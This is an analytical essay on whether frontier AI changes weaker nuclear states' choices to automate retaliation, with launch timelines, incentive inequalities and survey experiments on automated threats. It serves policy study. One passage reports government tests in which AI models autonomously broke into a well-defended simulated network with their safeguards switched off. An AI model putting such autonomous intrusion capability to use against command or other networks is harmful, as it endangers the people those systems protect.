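Short-range weapons are the hardest to keep under these controls. Pakistan introduced the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 to 70 km, in 2011 to deter a fast Indian invasion. Its crew would have to operate close to the fighting, where they could lose contact with headquarters or be captured. Pakistani officials insist that the NCA would keep central control of every weapon, including the Nasr, throughout a war. Khan instead expects "partial pre-delegation", in which commanders who hold assembled weapons have standing instructions for a communications breakdown. He thinks Pakistan is highly unlikely to send the weapons to the field unassembled,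 because a surprise attack could then leave the crews unable to fire.

Khan knows the organisation well, but this is his inference, and the instructions are secret. The arrangement would be a dead hand only if they tell a commander to fire, and they might instead tell him to move or wait for a messenger.

Pakistan would also have more time to decide whether to use a Nasr than to decide whether to answer a missile attack. Khalid Kidwai, who led the SPD for many years, described the feared invasion as eight or nine brigades attacking within two to four days. Invaders advancing at 3 km an hour would take ten hours to reach a launcher 30 km behind the front, so software that saved a few seconds would make little difference.

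### Minutes between India and Pakistan

The timeline is much tighter for ballistic missiles. The flight-time calculation used for Pyongyang reduces to a coasting time of about

time in seconds ≈ √(2 × distance in metres ÷ 9.81)

With 30 seconds added for the powered climb, an Indian missile fired at Islamabad from 400 km away would take about 316 seconds. A Pakistani missile fired at New Delhi from 600 km away would take about 380 seconds. Lewis's *Night of Murder* gives similar figures of under six minutes for India's Pralay missile to reach Islamabad and about seven minutes for Pakistan's Shaheen to reach New Delhi.

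Scientific American reports that a radar of the kind India bought from Israel could detect a missile and work out its course within 110 seconds of launch, and that a missile on a low path could reach New Delhi in as little as five minutes. The table is based on the generous assumptions that Pakistan has an equally good radar and that officers need one minute to check the track and another to reach the leader.

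| Seconds | Islamabad, from 400 km | New Delhi, from 600 km | New Delhi, low path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 316 | 380 | 300 |
| Detecting the missile and its course | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Checking the track | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Reaching the leader | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Left to decide, send the order and launch | 86 | 150 | 70 |

Lewis is more pessimistic and thinks it extremely unlikely that a warning would reach either prime minister before the missile arrived. American staff once took eight minutes to establish that a warning was false, which is longer than any flight time in the table.

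Software that checked the track and alerted the leader instantly would save up to two minutes, giving a leader in Islamabad 206 seconds instead of 86. A machine that also made the decision could use nearly all of that time for the launch, but nobody would have time to notice a mistake. Neither system could determine from the track whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. India would face the same uncertainty, because Pakistan also has conventional missiles.

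Low-flying cruise missiles leave even less time. A missile flying 50 m above the ground would come into a ground-level radar's view about 25 km away. At 850 metres per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, it would arrive 29 seconds later.

An accident shows why acting on such a track would be dangerous. On 9 March 2022, India mistakenly fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said its air-defence centre detected the missile at 6:43 p.m. and that it crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. The radar data were correct, but a rule that ordered retaliation for any missile arriving from India would have started a war over a maintenance error.

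It is also unclear what Pakistan would gain from a faster decision. If its warheads were still in storage, crews could not assemble and launch them in five minutes. Once crews had assembled the weapons and spread them around the country, many would probably survive an attack, so Pakistan could wait. The most dangerous time is when some weapons are ready but still close to their bases.

Khan considers launch on warning unlikely for both countries, because neither can count on timely and accurate warning. He expects them to launch only on a leader's order. But he notes that both are moving towards readier arsenals, which could make launch on warning more feasible.

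### What Pakistan could build

Pakistan already has several parts of a dead hand. Khan describes mobile launchers, hardened silos and backup communication links, and the SPD has trained staff who could carry out orders prepared in advance. Pakistan also has reason to fear a decapitation strike. In May 2025, India hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, the city where the army and the SPD have their headquarters.

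A fully automatic version would fit Pakistan's strategy badly. In 2002, Kidwai named four conditions that could lead Pakistan to use nuclear weapons: losing a large part of its territory, losing a large part of its forces, economic strangulation and severe internal instability. Khan explains that Pakistan keeps these conditions vague so that India cannot calculate how far it can safely go. They would be as hard to automate as the trigger in North Korea's law, since no sensor can determine when a naval blockade has become strangulation. A narrower machine could respond only to nuclear explosions and lost contact, as Perimeter did, but it would not help deter a conventional invasion, which is what Pakistan most wants to deter.

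Pakistan's missile warning is probably patchy. It has Swedish radar aircraft and Chinese HQ-9 air-defence batteries with their own radars. These systems work well enough against aircraft. *How Technology Is Breaking Crisis Management In Nuclear South Asia* describes real-time tracking of Indian aircraft during the 2019 crisis, which sped up Pakistan's response. Tracking a ballistic missile early enough is harder. Khan wrote in 2019 that Pakistan was far behind India in space and information technology.

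China could fill some of the gaps. In June 2025, Pakistan's government said that China had offered it KJ-500 airborne radar aircraft and the HQ-19, a system for intercepting ballistic missiles. The following month, an Indian general claimed that China had given Pakistan live information about Indian deployments during the May fighting, but Munir rejected claims of outside support. Kristensen and Korda report that China is also building its own early-warning system. If a Chinese satellite spotted an Indian launch after 40 seconds and the warning took another 30 to reach Pakistan, Pakistan would learn of the launch 40 seconds sooner than from a radar that detected it after 110 seconds. The satellite warning would be more valuable as an independent check on the radar, though Pakistan would depend on China for it.

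Pakistan is better placed for machine-learning decision support than North Korea. Its air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, and it can obtain satellite images from China as well as from its own satellites. It could realistically use machine learning to search those images for Indian launchers or aircraft. It could also use software to help match reports from the three services, since the National Command Center already combines them. But the air force having this centre does not show that the SPD uses machine learning.

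A classifier for Indian missile attacks would be much harder to train. India and Pakistan notify each other of ballistic missile tests, so Pakistan knows when to record one and how to label the result. But India's main missile test range is on its east coast, roughly 1,700 km from Lahore. A ground radar near Lahore could detect a missile there only after it had climbed above 200 km, and the missile would be flying away over the Bay of Bengal. These recordings would not show what an attack on Pakistan looks like.

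Frontier language models are the easiest of the four technologies for Pakistan to obtain. Its military could download and run an open-weight model, and Pakistan faces far fewer trade restrictions than North Korea. Pakistan currently lacks the resources to train a competitive frontier model.

Pakistan publicly favours human control. It endorsed a 2024 international document on military AI that calls for humans to keep control of decisions on nuclear use. In September 2025, Defence Minister Khawaja Asif told the UN Security Council that AI shortens decision time and narrows the window for diplomacy. These statements are some evidence of intent, but they do not describe the SPD's software, and the government publishes almost nothing about how its nuclear communications work. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*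 that fear of falling behind could push a state towards more automation or launch on warning. Pakistan has obvious reasons to fear falling behind.

### India

India's Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council, headed by the prime minister, that can approve nuclear use. The Strategic Forces Command carries out the order, according to IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*. India's stated policy since 2003 has been not to use nuclear weapons first. If India keeps to that policy, it has little to gain from a system that fires on a radar warning.

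India is better able to automate than Pakistan. It has missile-defence radars and a very large software industry. SIPRI reports plans for 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites and research into deep learning for radar. But India's missile detection still has gaps. The head of Digantara, an Indian company developing space-based missile detection, told The Week (2026) that the interceptions in the 2025 conflict relied on radar and happened only as the missiles were coming down. He has a product to sell, but his account is plausible. Pakistan's Ababeel missile, designed to release several warheads on different paths, would make tracking harder.

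Saalman finds signs that India uses AI to manufacture nuclear-capable missiles, which is very different from using it to decide when to fire them. Indian officials say little about nuclear uses of AI. In 2025 India argued at the United Nations that human judgement over autonomous weapons is essential, but it has not endorsed the document that Pakistan signed.

The case for automation could get stronger if India's forces become more ready to fire. National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026) reports SIPRI's estimate that India now has 12 warheads on missiles in peacetime. India's government has not confirmed this. South Asian Voices (2026) attributes the change mainly to China but predicts that it will alarm Pakistan too.

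AI may be more useful to India for finding Pakistan's launchers than for controlling its own. Lewis cites research by Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang, who found Indian officials and strategists "flirting" with a pre-emptive strike on Pakistan's nuclear forces. Indian critics accused Clary and Narang of selecting evidence to fit their argument, but Lewis finds it persuasive. If Clary and Narang are right, better Indian image analysis could push Pakistan to disperse its weapons earlier, and so to delegate launch authority earlier, even if neither country used AI in its launch chain.

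### Israel

Israel has the strongest technical base of the three. It builds Green Pine radars, which track ballistic missiles for its Arrow interceptors, and the United States has stationed another powerful radar in the Negev desert. Israel also benefits from distance. By the same formula, a missile fired from Iran, 1,500 km away, would coast for about nine minutes, nearly twice as long as one fired at Islamabad from 400 km.

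Israel has also used machine learning in war. Journalists have reported on two systems, Habsora and Lavender, that suggested buildings and people in Gaza as targets for conventional attack. These reports raise serious questions about how carefully officers checked the suggestions, but they do not show that Israel uses similar software to control nuclear weapons.

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and has never published how it would order their use. This secrecy would make a dead hand less effective at deterring enemies. Israel could tell them about the system privately, but it has other ways to protect its ability to retaliate, including submarines that many analysts believe can carry nuclear missiles. None of its current enemies is known to have a nuclear weapon that could destroy its leadership and forces in a single strike.

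### Ability and motive

Israel could probably automate more of its launch chain than Pakistan could, but it has less reason to. Pakistan has the strongest motive of the three to prepare for the loss of its leaders. But standing orders to trusted officers would meet that need, cost less than a machine, and keep Pakistan's nuclear thresholds vague.

| State and technology | Could build | Has reason to build | Is known to have built |
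|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan: dead hand | Yes, with officers; an automatic version would be less reliable | Strong for standing orders, weak for an automatic launch | No; Khan considers partial pre-delegation likely in war |
| Pakistan: missile warning | Partly; would need China's help for satellite warning | Strong, mainly to alert leaders and move forces | Air-defence radars, but not a full warning network |
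| Pakistan: machine-learning support | Yes for images and data fusion; doubtful for classifying attacks | Strong | A military AI centre, but no confirmed nuclear use |
| Pakistan: frontier language model | Could run one, but not train one | Moderate, for staff work | No confirmed nuclear use |
| India: dead hand | Yes | Weak while it keeps to no first use and can retaliate later | No |
| India: missile warning | Yes; satellite warning is still in development | Strong, against both China and Pakistan | Missile-defence radars |
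| India: machine-learning support | Yes | Strong, especially for finding launchers | Conventional uses; nuclear uses unclear |
| India: frontier language model | Could run one and train smaller models | Moderate, for staff work | No confirmed nuclear use |
| Israel: dead hand | Yes | Weak; secrecy reduces its value | No |
| Israel: missile warning | Yes, with American help | Strong, because of conventional missile attacks | Yes |
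| Israel: machine-learning support | Yes | Strong for conventional war | Yes for conventional targeting; nuclear uses unknown |
| Israel: frontier language model | Could run one and train smaller models | Moderate, for intelligence and staff work | No confirmed nuclear use |

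## Whether frontier AI changes the choice to automate

North Korea and Pakistan could both set up some kind of dead hand without a frontier model. Even if a weaker nuclear state's ministers often mention frontier AI, it has changed the decision to automate only if the state's leaders would have chosen differently with the same enemies, weapons and sensors in a world where nobody had frontier AI.

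### A test for the difference

A rough inequality shows where AI could matter. A leader who fears decapitation has reason to automate retaliation if

p × g × v > f × h

Here p is the yearly chance of an attack that kills or isolates the leadership, v is the value the leader puts on retaliating, and h is the harm from a mistaken launch. Compared with the next best arrangement, such as officers with standing orders, the machine raises the chance of retaliation by g and the yearly chance of a mistaken launch by f.

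Suppose p is 1 per cent and the leader considers v and h equally large. If nobody would retaliate without the machine, and the machine would work half the time, g is 50 per cent and the leader would accept at most one mistaken launch in 200 years. If officers would already retaliate 40 per cent of the time, g falls to 10 per cent and the limit becomes one in 1,000 years. No leader calculates like this, but the example shows how much the case for a machine depends on how well the alternatives would work.

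A rival's AI could raise p, or raise g by making the alternatives less reliable. The state's own AI could lower f. It could also lower only the leader's estimate of f, which would have the same effect on the decision.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that a state's willingness to take risks with AI depends mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a first strike. Other things being equal, he expects highly vulnerable states, "such as North Korea or even Pakistan", to find automation more tempting. But these states were vulnerable long before frontier AI, so this theory alone does not establish whether frontier AI changes their choice to automate.

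The most convincing evidence that frontier AI had changed the choice to automate would be an internal document in which planners gave a rival's AI as their reason. Historians have internal papers from the Soviet debate over automation in 1985, but outsiders have no comparable papers from North Korea or Pakistan. Finding a trained model in a launch system where relays would have been enough could also provide evidence.

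A change soon after a rival fielded AI for tracking launchers would suggest a link, but timing is weak evidence at the moment because so much else is changing. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists several other causes of nuclear risk, including India's air strikes deep inside Pakistan and the expiry of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces. The United States is also planning a large missile defence called Golden Dome, which could make a small arsenal less threatening. Any of these could make a weaker state more nervous even without frontier AI.

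### The case for little change

Past decisions to automate nuclear retaliation had causes other than frontier AI. Soviet engineers began work on Perimeter in 1974. North Korea adopted its clause on automatic retaliation on 8 September 2022, about twelve weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2019, Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American dead hand that would use AI, but their reason was the speed and stealth of new missiles.

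This argument from timing only covers decisions that leaders had already made. The constitutional change that lets Kim delegate nuclear use dates from March 2026, when frontier AI was constantly in the news. The killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, three weeks earlier is a simpler explanation for the change than AI. But Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Their report doesn't show that AI helped to find Khamenei. If AI did help, it may have influenced Pyongyang indirectly, by making North Korea's enemies more capable.

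Frontier models also don't supply what weaker states lack most: sensors, communication links that would survive an attack, and trusted people.

### Other answers to the same fear

A state can protect its ability to retaliate without giving a machine any part in the decision. To prepare for the loss of its leaders, it can delegate launch authority in advance or name a successor, neither of which requires new technology.

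Mobile launchers reduce the risk of losing weapons in an attack, and both North Korea and Pakistan have them. Quiet submarines are even harder to find, but neither country yet has a submarine force that can reliably stay hidden and receive orders.

Building more weapons also helps. In the illustration near the start, an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, so an arsenal of 60 had a nearly 5 per cent chance of losing everything. With 90 warheads, that chance falls to

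0.95^90 ≈ 1 per cent

North Korea already holds enough material for at least 90 warheads, and Perry World House sees no sign that it wants to slow its development of delivery systems. China has made a similar choice on a larger scale, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect its arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. SIPRI says one reason is probably worry about advanced American conventional weapons. China has responded by building missiles, and has publicly agreed with the United States that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

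Schwartz and Horowitz argue that stronger second-strike forces would make automation less tempting, at least for defence. But the weapons that reassured North Korea would alarm its neighbours. Stronger forces also wouldn't satisfy a state that wanted automation to make its threats more believable.

Autonomy adds an option that the Soviet Union lacked in the 1980s. Uncrewed submarines or aircraft could carry nuclear weapons for months without returning to base, which Horowitz thinks could make retaliation more reliable for countries with few launch platforms. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously. But a vehicle out of contact for months must either wait for an order or act without one, so its owner still faces the old communications problem. Most states will probably want more control over their weapons. In 2016 General Robin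 Rand, who then commanded America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said of the new B-21 bomber that he liked "the man in the loop" very much.

### Finding launchers and submarines

Mobile launchers reassure their owner only as long as a rival cannot find them. Machine learning could combine satellite images, drone footage and intercepted signals quickly enough to follow launchers almost continuously. If this raised the chance of destroying each warhead from 95 to 99 per cent, the chance of losing all 60 would jump from about 5 per cent to

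0.99^60 ≈ 55 per cent

The owner would need about 300 warheads to restore the earlier odds. An arsenal of 4,400 warheads would still have about 44 left. SIPRI similarly expects large and varied forces to remain fairly secure, but says smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable.

Russia provides the best evidence of a nuclear state reacting to such weapons. Its revised doctrine of November 2024 puts more emphasis on air attacks as grounds for nuclear use and explicitly includes drones. SIPRI connects this with Ukrainian drones, including AI-enabled ones that have struck Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. The connection with AI is weak, because a drone with a human pilot can do the same damage. The revision also changed Russia's stated conditions for nuclear use without giving the decision to a machine.

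Turning a sighting into a successful strike is difficult. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Horowitz wrote with two colleagues, describes an argument that satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with drones and other aircraft, could track launchers in real time. At 40 km per hour, a launcher can travel 16 km between passes, so drones would have to keep it in view until the next one, probably over hostile territory. Horowitz adds that the attacker must follow every launcher at once and get a weapon to each before it moves, while the defender does everything it can to hide them.

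Much of this work also suits narrow models trained on images, which militaries would have even without frontier AI. They would lose only the extra help that frontier models could give by writing the software that combines the sources, or by acting as agents that decide where a drone should look next.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, argued against the best case for using AI to find submarines. That case is that software could combine sonar with sensors that detect the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull, and with satellite radar that picks up faint wakes on the surface. Winter-Levy pointed out that radar barely penetrates seawater, modern submarines make very little noise, and a defender can create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine underwater. He also cited an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines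 to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

That is reassuring for the United States, whose submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, but much less so for North Korea. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines fairly well without frontier AI, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open sea. A few noisy submarines that stay near known ports would be even easier to follow.

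Faster AI progress could weaken these objections. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could threaten the retaliation on which deterrence between great powers depends. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, agreed that very rapid progress might change the calculation, but she doubted that a president would trust an AI system's report of where all of China's weapons were. Her doubt would do little to reassure a weaker state, which cannot know how much its enemy trusts the system.

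Even if tracking launchers works, it does not make a dead hand more useful, because a dead hand is designed for the loss of leaders, and it cannot fire missiles that have been destroyed. A state that expects to lose its launchers has more reason to scatter them early, let their crews fire without further orders, or strike first. It also has more reason to launch on warning, if its sensors are good enough to attempt it.

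AI might also speed up conventional war, so that a state could lose its headquarters before its leaders had decided anything. Horowitz thinks fear of this could encourage launch on warning and pre-delegation, but he points out that nuclear states already plan for rapid conventional defeat. The effect may be small where leaders already have almost no time to decide, as in Pyongyang.

### Breaking into command networks

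An attacker that cannot destroy the launchers may be able to stop the launch order from reaching them. AI has recently become much better at the hacking this might involve. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two models, both made by OpenAI, broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

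The attacks were also cheap. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. The models also built or repaired their own tools. However, the conditions favoured them. The institute had switched off their safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

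A nuclear command network may be much harder to reach than a company's. If it has no connection to the outside, the attacker needs an insider, a compromised supplier or access to the radio signals. A launch circuit made of relays has no software to exploit. Recent real attacks have also been less inventive than the test results might suggest. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none exploited a new weakness.

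Fear of hackers in nuclear command also began long before frontier AI. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, recounts that after watching *WarGames*, President Reagan reportedly asked his advisers pointed questions about the security of nuclear computer systems. The cost and speed of an attack have since changed, while the United States is replacing analogue parts of its NC3 with digital ones. Hays expects the digital equipment to be faster and more resilient, but also to have new weaknesses.

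Better hacking strengthens the case for isolated, hard-wired systems over networked ones that learn from data. A learned model needs a regular supply of data and occasional retraining, and an attacker could exploit each connection or update. A sealed order in a safe is more secure still, because a hacker cannot change it remotely.

Hacking also makes any dead hand more dangerous. A hacker who disabled the communication links could make it seem that the leadership was dead. Perimeter had some protection because it required signs of nuclear explosions. If a system acted on lost contact alone, a hacker in a third country could start a nuclear war. In the inequality, better hacking raises g, because ordinary orders may not get through, but it also raises f.

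Weaker states can also use AI to look for security flaws in their own networks, although they may have to rely on older or less capable models. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. The gap later narrowed, but AISI warns that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps in hacking ability. A state with a few isolated networks could compensate by having people inspect those networks closely.

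### Writing the software at home

Software has delayed missile-warning systems even in rich countries, as at NORAD. A frontier model could write much of the code for a smaller system, including the parts that join radar detections into tracks and combine reports from different services. The evidence that a weaker state could benefit is indirect. In the Zero Energy tests, models wrote working tools for an unfamiliar network, a task at least as hard as much routine military programming. A state can also run capable open-weight models on its own servers.

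The finished program could be an ordinary rule-based system, in which case frontier AI would have made the older technology cheaper to build.

Testing would remain slow. If a warning system runs for T years without a false alarm, its operators can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about

3 ÷ T false alarms a year

One year without a false alarm therefore shows only that the system gives fewer than about three a year. Showing that it gives fewer than one every 30 years would take 90 years without a false alarm. Simulations are much faster, but they include only the faults that somebody has thought of, and NORAD's engineers had not planned for a chip that turned zeros into twos.

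A weaker state could still use frontier AI to alert its leaders and move its forces, since a false alarm would then mean some wasted fuel and lost sleep. But it would be a poor reason to automate a launch, because it would not give the state another sensor to check an alarm against, and the remaining risk of error would be hard to measure.

### Trusting the machine's judgement

Leaders may also come to trust machines more than they should. According to Horowitz, people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and finally about as much as it deserves. He considers the period of overconfidence the most dangerous for nuclear stability.

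Horowitz's best evidence comes from experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues on a monitoring task. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events when the aid failed to point them out, and sometimes followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The same problem appeared in war in 2003, when false confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to friendly fire. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it, which is worrying if a government's senior leaders are new to the technology.

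Frontier AI can give plausible answers to vague questions, which older automation could not do. Relays cannot determine whether a command system is "in danger", as North Korea's law puts it, or whether a blockade amounts to economic strangulation, one of Pakistan's conditions for nuclear use. A language model will produce an answer to either question. A ruler who distrusts his officers might find that attractive, because a language model might seem able to replace their judgement as well as their obedience, which a relay can already replace. Horowitz argues that autocrats in general can use AI and robots to depend less on soldiers who may turn against them.

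This possibility is conjecture, and the models' limitations are reasons to doubt it. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answers when asked the same question again, which makes them a poor basis for a launch rule. SIPRI also judged in 2025 that AI is good at predicting where a missile will land but much less reliable at inferring what an enemy intends. Models have improved since then, but better reasoning cannot recover facts that the enemy has hidden.

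Rulers also dislike giving up control. A leader who trusts a model's advice can still give the order himself, so misplaced trust is more likely to lead to a bad human decision than to an automatic launch. SIPRI expects AI advice to be most dangerous where forces can launch within minutes, and less so where warheads are in storage. It recommends requiring several people to authorise any nuclear use. Pakistan's command authority at least formally provides for this, while North Korea's law gives Kim the decision.

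### Rivals' AI and the state's own

| Route | Whose AI? | What evidence supports | What remains conjecture | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding launchers and submarines | A rival's | Militaries search images with machine learning | Tracking and destroying a whole force at once | More launchers, early dispersal, pre-delegation |
| Faster conventional war | A rival's | American forces used AI for analysis and planning in Iran | Leaders losing so quickly that they cannot decide | Pre-delegation, launch on warning |
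| Hacking | A rival's or a third party's | Models broke into a well-defended test network | Breaking into an isolated nuclear network | Hard-wired circuits, written orders |
| Writing software | The state's own | Models write working code | A weaker state using it for dependable missile warning | Rule-based warning software, data fusion |
| Trusting machine advice | The state's own | People over-trust automated aids in experiments | A ruler giving a model launch authority | Decision support; possibly a learned trigger |

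A rival's AI is more likely to change a weaker state's choice than the state's own AI, because it can affect a state that has no models. The most direct evidence is for hacking, at which models improved greatly between April and December 2026. Tracking could have a larger effect on a small arsenal, but it depends on drones, missiles and communications as well as software. Both give a weaker state reasons to protect its weapons differently, mainly through measures that use no AI, such as dispersing launchers or giving officers orders in advance.

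A state's own AI could improve its warning software and staff work, but that gives it little reason to remove people from the launch decision. Without frontier models, North Korea and Pakistan would probably make the same choice about a fully automatic launch, but they might disperse their weapons later in a crisis or give fewer officers advance authority to fire. That difference is an inference from their incentives, and no planning document confirms it.

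A system that relied on a model to judge whether a vague trigger had been met would be an exception, because a relay cannot make that judgment. If a state built such a system, frontier AI would have made possible a kind of automation unavailable to the Soviet Union.

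## Whether the word "AI" changes threats and agreements

A government could describe the same launch circuit as a switch, an automatic system or artificial intelligence. The wording matters if it makes an enemy more likely to give way or determines whether a pledge covers the circuit. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), published in *International Organization* in January, reports three British survey experiments that come closest to testing the effect on an enemy.

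### A Russian threat over Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

Participants then read one of two endings. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he had announced that a computer would make the final decision and that Russia's "artificial intelligence systems" would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order.

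Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, which measured the threat's credibility. They rated their support for crossing it, which measured the threat's effectiveness. They also rated the risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

The second experiment dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, because they might have exaggerated the contrast. The third tested this milder wording on members of parliament (MPs). Because there were so few MPs, each read both endings, in random order.

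| Effect of automation | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the red line | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived risk of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

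In the first experiment, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. But between 42 and 47 per cent supported crossing it whichever ending they read. Schwartz and Horowitz also predicted that automation would make Russia seem more threatening, raise support for military spending and lower support for nuclear disarmament. They found no significant effect on any of these, perhaps because an ordinary nuclear threat had already pushed answers close to their limits.

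The MPs' results are harder to interpret. On average they gave nearly the same chance of nuclear use with Putin in control (38.5 per cent) as with the machine in control (39.1 per cent). Yet about ten fewer of them would have crossed the red line when the threat was automated. If automation made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about two of every 100 such studies. This is only moderately strong evidence, because the MPs answered three main questions, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance.

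Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could bargain with, and chosen the safer course. Or they may have thought that the unprecedented use of an automated launch system would give them a better excuse to give voters for backing down. The first explanation also assumes that the MPs disliked uncertain odds, because someone who weighed only the expected harm would treat a 39 per cent estimate the same however sure they were of it. People often do dislike uncertain odds, but the experiment did not measure how sure the MPs were.

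*Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), includes a comparison that appears only in the appendix of the journal article. Participants first read a vaguer warning, in which Putin told NATO not to attack his forces and said Russian radars and satellites could detect an attack, but did not mention nuclear weapons. Making the nuclear threat explicit increased MPs' reluctance to cross the red line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat increased it by another 0.18 points, about half as much.

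In their August 2026 summary of the work for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that automation made members of the public over 13 points more likely to expect a Russian launch. In the journal article, the first experiment's figure for this is 12.3 points, and "over thirteen" refers to the risk of an accident. The difference is small, but more readers will have seen the higher figure.

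### What the experiments can't separate

Every participant who read about a machine read about an AI, never about relays, a timer or a computer following fixed instructions. The experiments therefore compare machine control with human control and cannot isolate the effect of the word "AI". Schwartz and Horowitz class the Soviet dead hand as a hard-coded system and reserve "AI" for programs that learn from data, but the scenario does not test that distinction.

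The two endings also differ in other ways. The automated one includes an extra public announcement by Putin, which puts more of his reputation at stake. Its trigger is also broader. The original threat concerned attacks on Russian forces in Estonia, while the machine would react to any NATO missile launch or deployment of strike aircraft that Russia's sensors detected. A participant could reasonably expect more launches, and more mistaken ones, from that rule even if a human applied it.

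The title of the War on the Rocks article nevertheless credits "artificial intelligence" with making threats more effective. The 2025 version's abstract made a similar claim about threats "backed by AI integration". The journal's abstract instead refers to "automated nuclear threats", which fits the evidence better. Participants who said they knew a lot about AI did not differ consistently in their responses from those who said they knew little. This hints that the label may not matter much, although someone who knows nothing about AI can still find the word frightening.

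An experiment with four groups could separate the effects:

| Group | Who or what launches | What participants are told it is |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Putin | A leader's decision |
| Plain machine | A circuit with three preset conditions | An automatic switch |
| Labelled machine | The same circuit, with the same conditions | An AI system |
| Learned machine | A trained model that judges whether NATO has intervened | An AI system |

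The trigger, the announcement and the intelligence report would be the same in all four cases. Comparing the human with the plain circuit would show the effect of automation, comparing the plain circuit with the one labelled "AI" would show the effect of the word, and comparing the labelled circuit with the trained model would show the effect of giving the machine judgement.

Such a study would have to be larger than the existing ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, a survey needs roughly

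people per group ≈ 16 × (spread of answers ÷ difference)²

Assuming the estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a 12-point difference requires 100 people per group. The effect of a single word is probably smaller. Detecting a 4-point difference would require 900 people per group, or 3,600 in total, which is more than the membership of a parliament. With about 400 people per group, the 2023 experiment could reliably have detected only differences of 6 points or more.

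### Why giving up control can strengthen a threat

The theory behind the experiments comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed enemy is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

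Schelling also described a weaker form, the "threat that leaves something to chance". Two climbers are roped together, and one wants something from the other. He can make a believable threat by moving closer to the edge, where either climber might slip, but not by threatening to jump. A leader can create a similar risk by putting forces on high alert or giving junior officers launch authority. Somebody must still choose to fire under those methods, whereas an automatic launcher removes that choice.

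A simple inequality shows what the machine has to achieve. The threatened country has reason to give way if

(q − a) × H > B

where q is the chance of a nuclear strike if it defies the threat, a is the chance of one if it complies, H is the harm a strike would do, and B is the value of what it would give up. Automation raises q. But a machine that makes mistakes also raises a, and a country that may suffer a strike either way gains less by complying.

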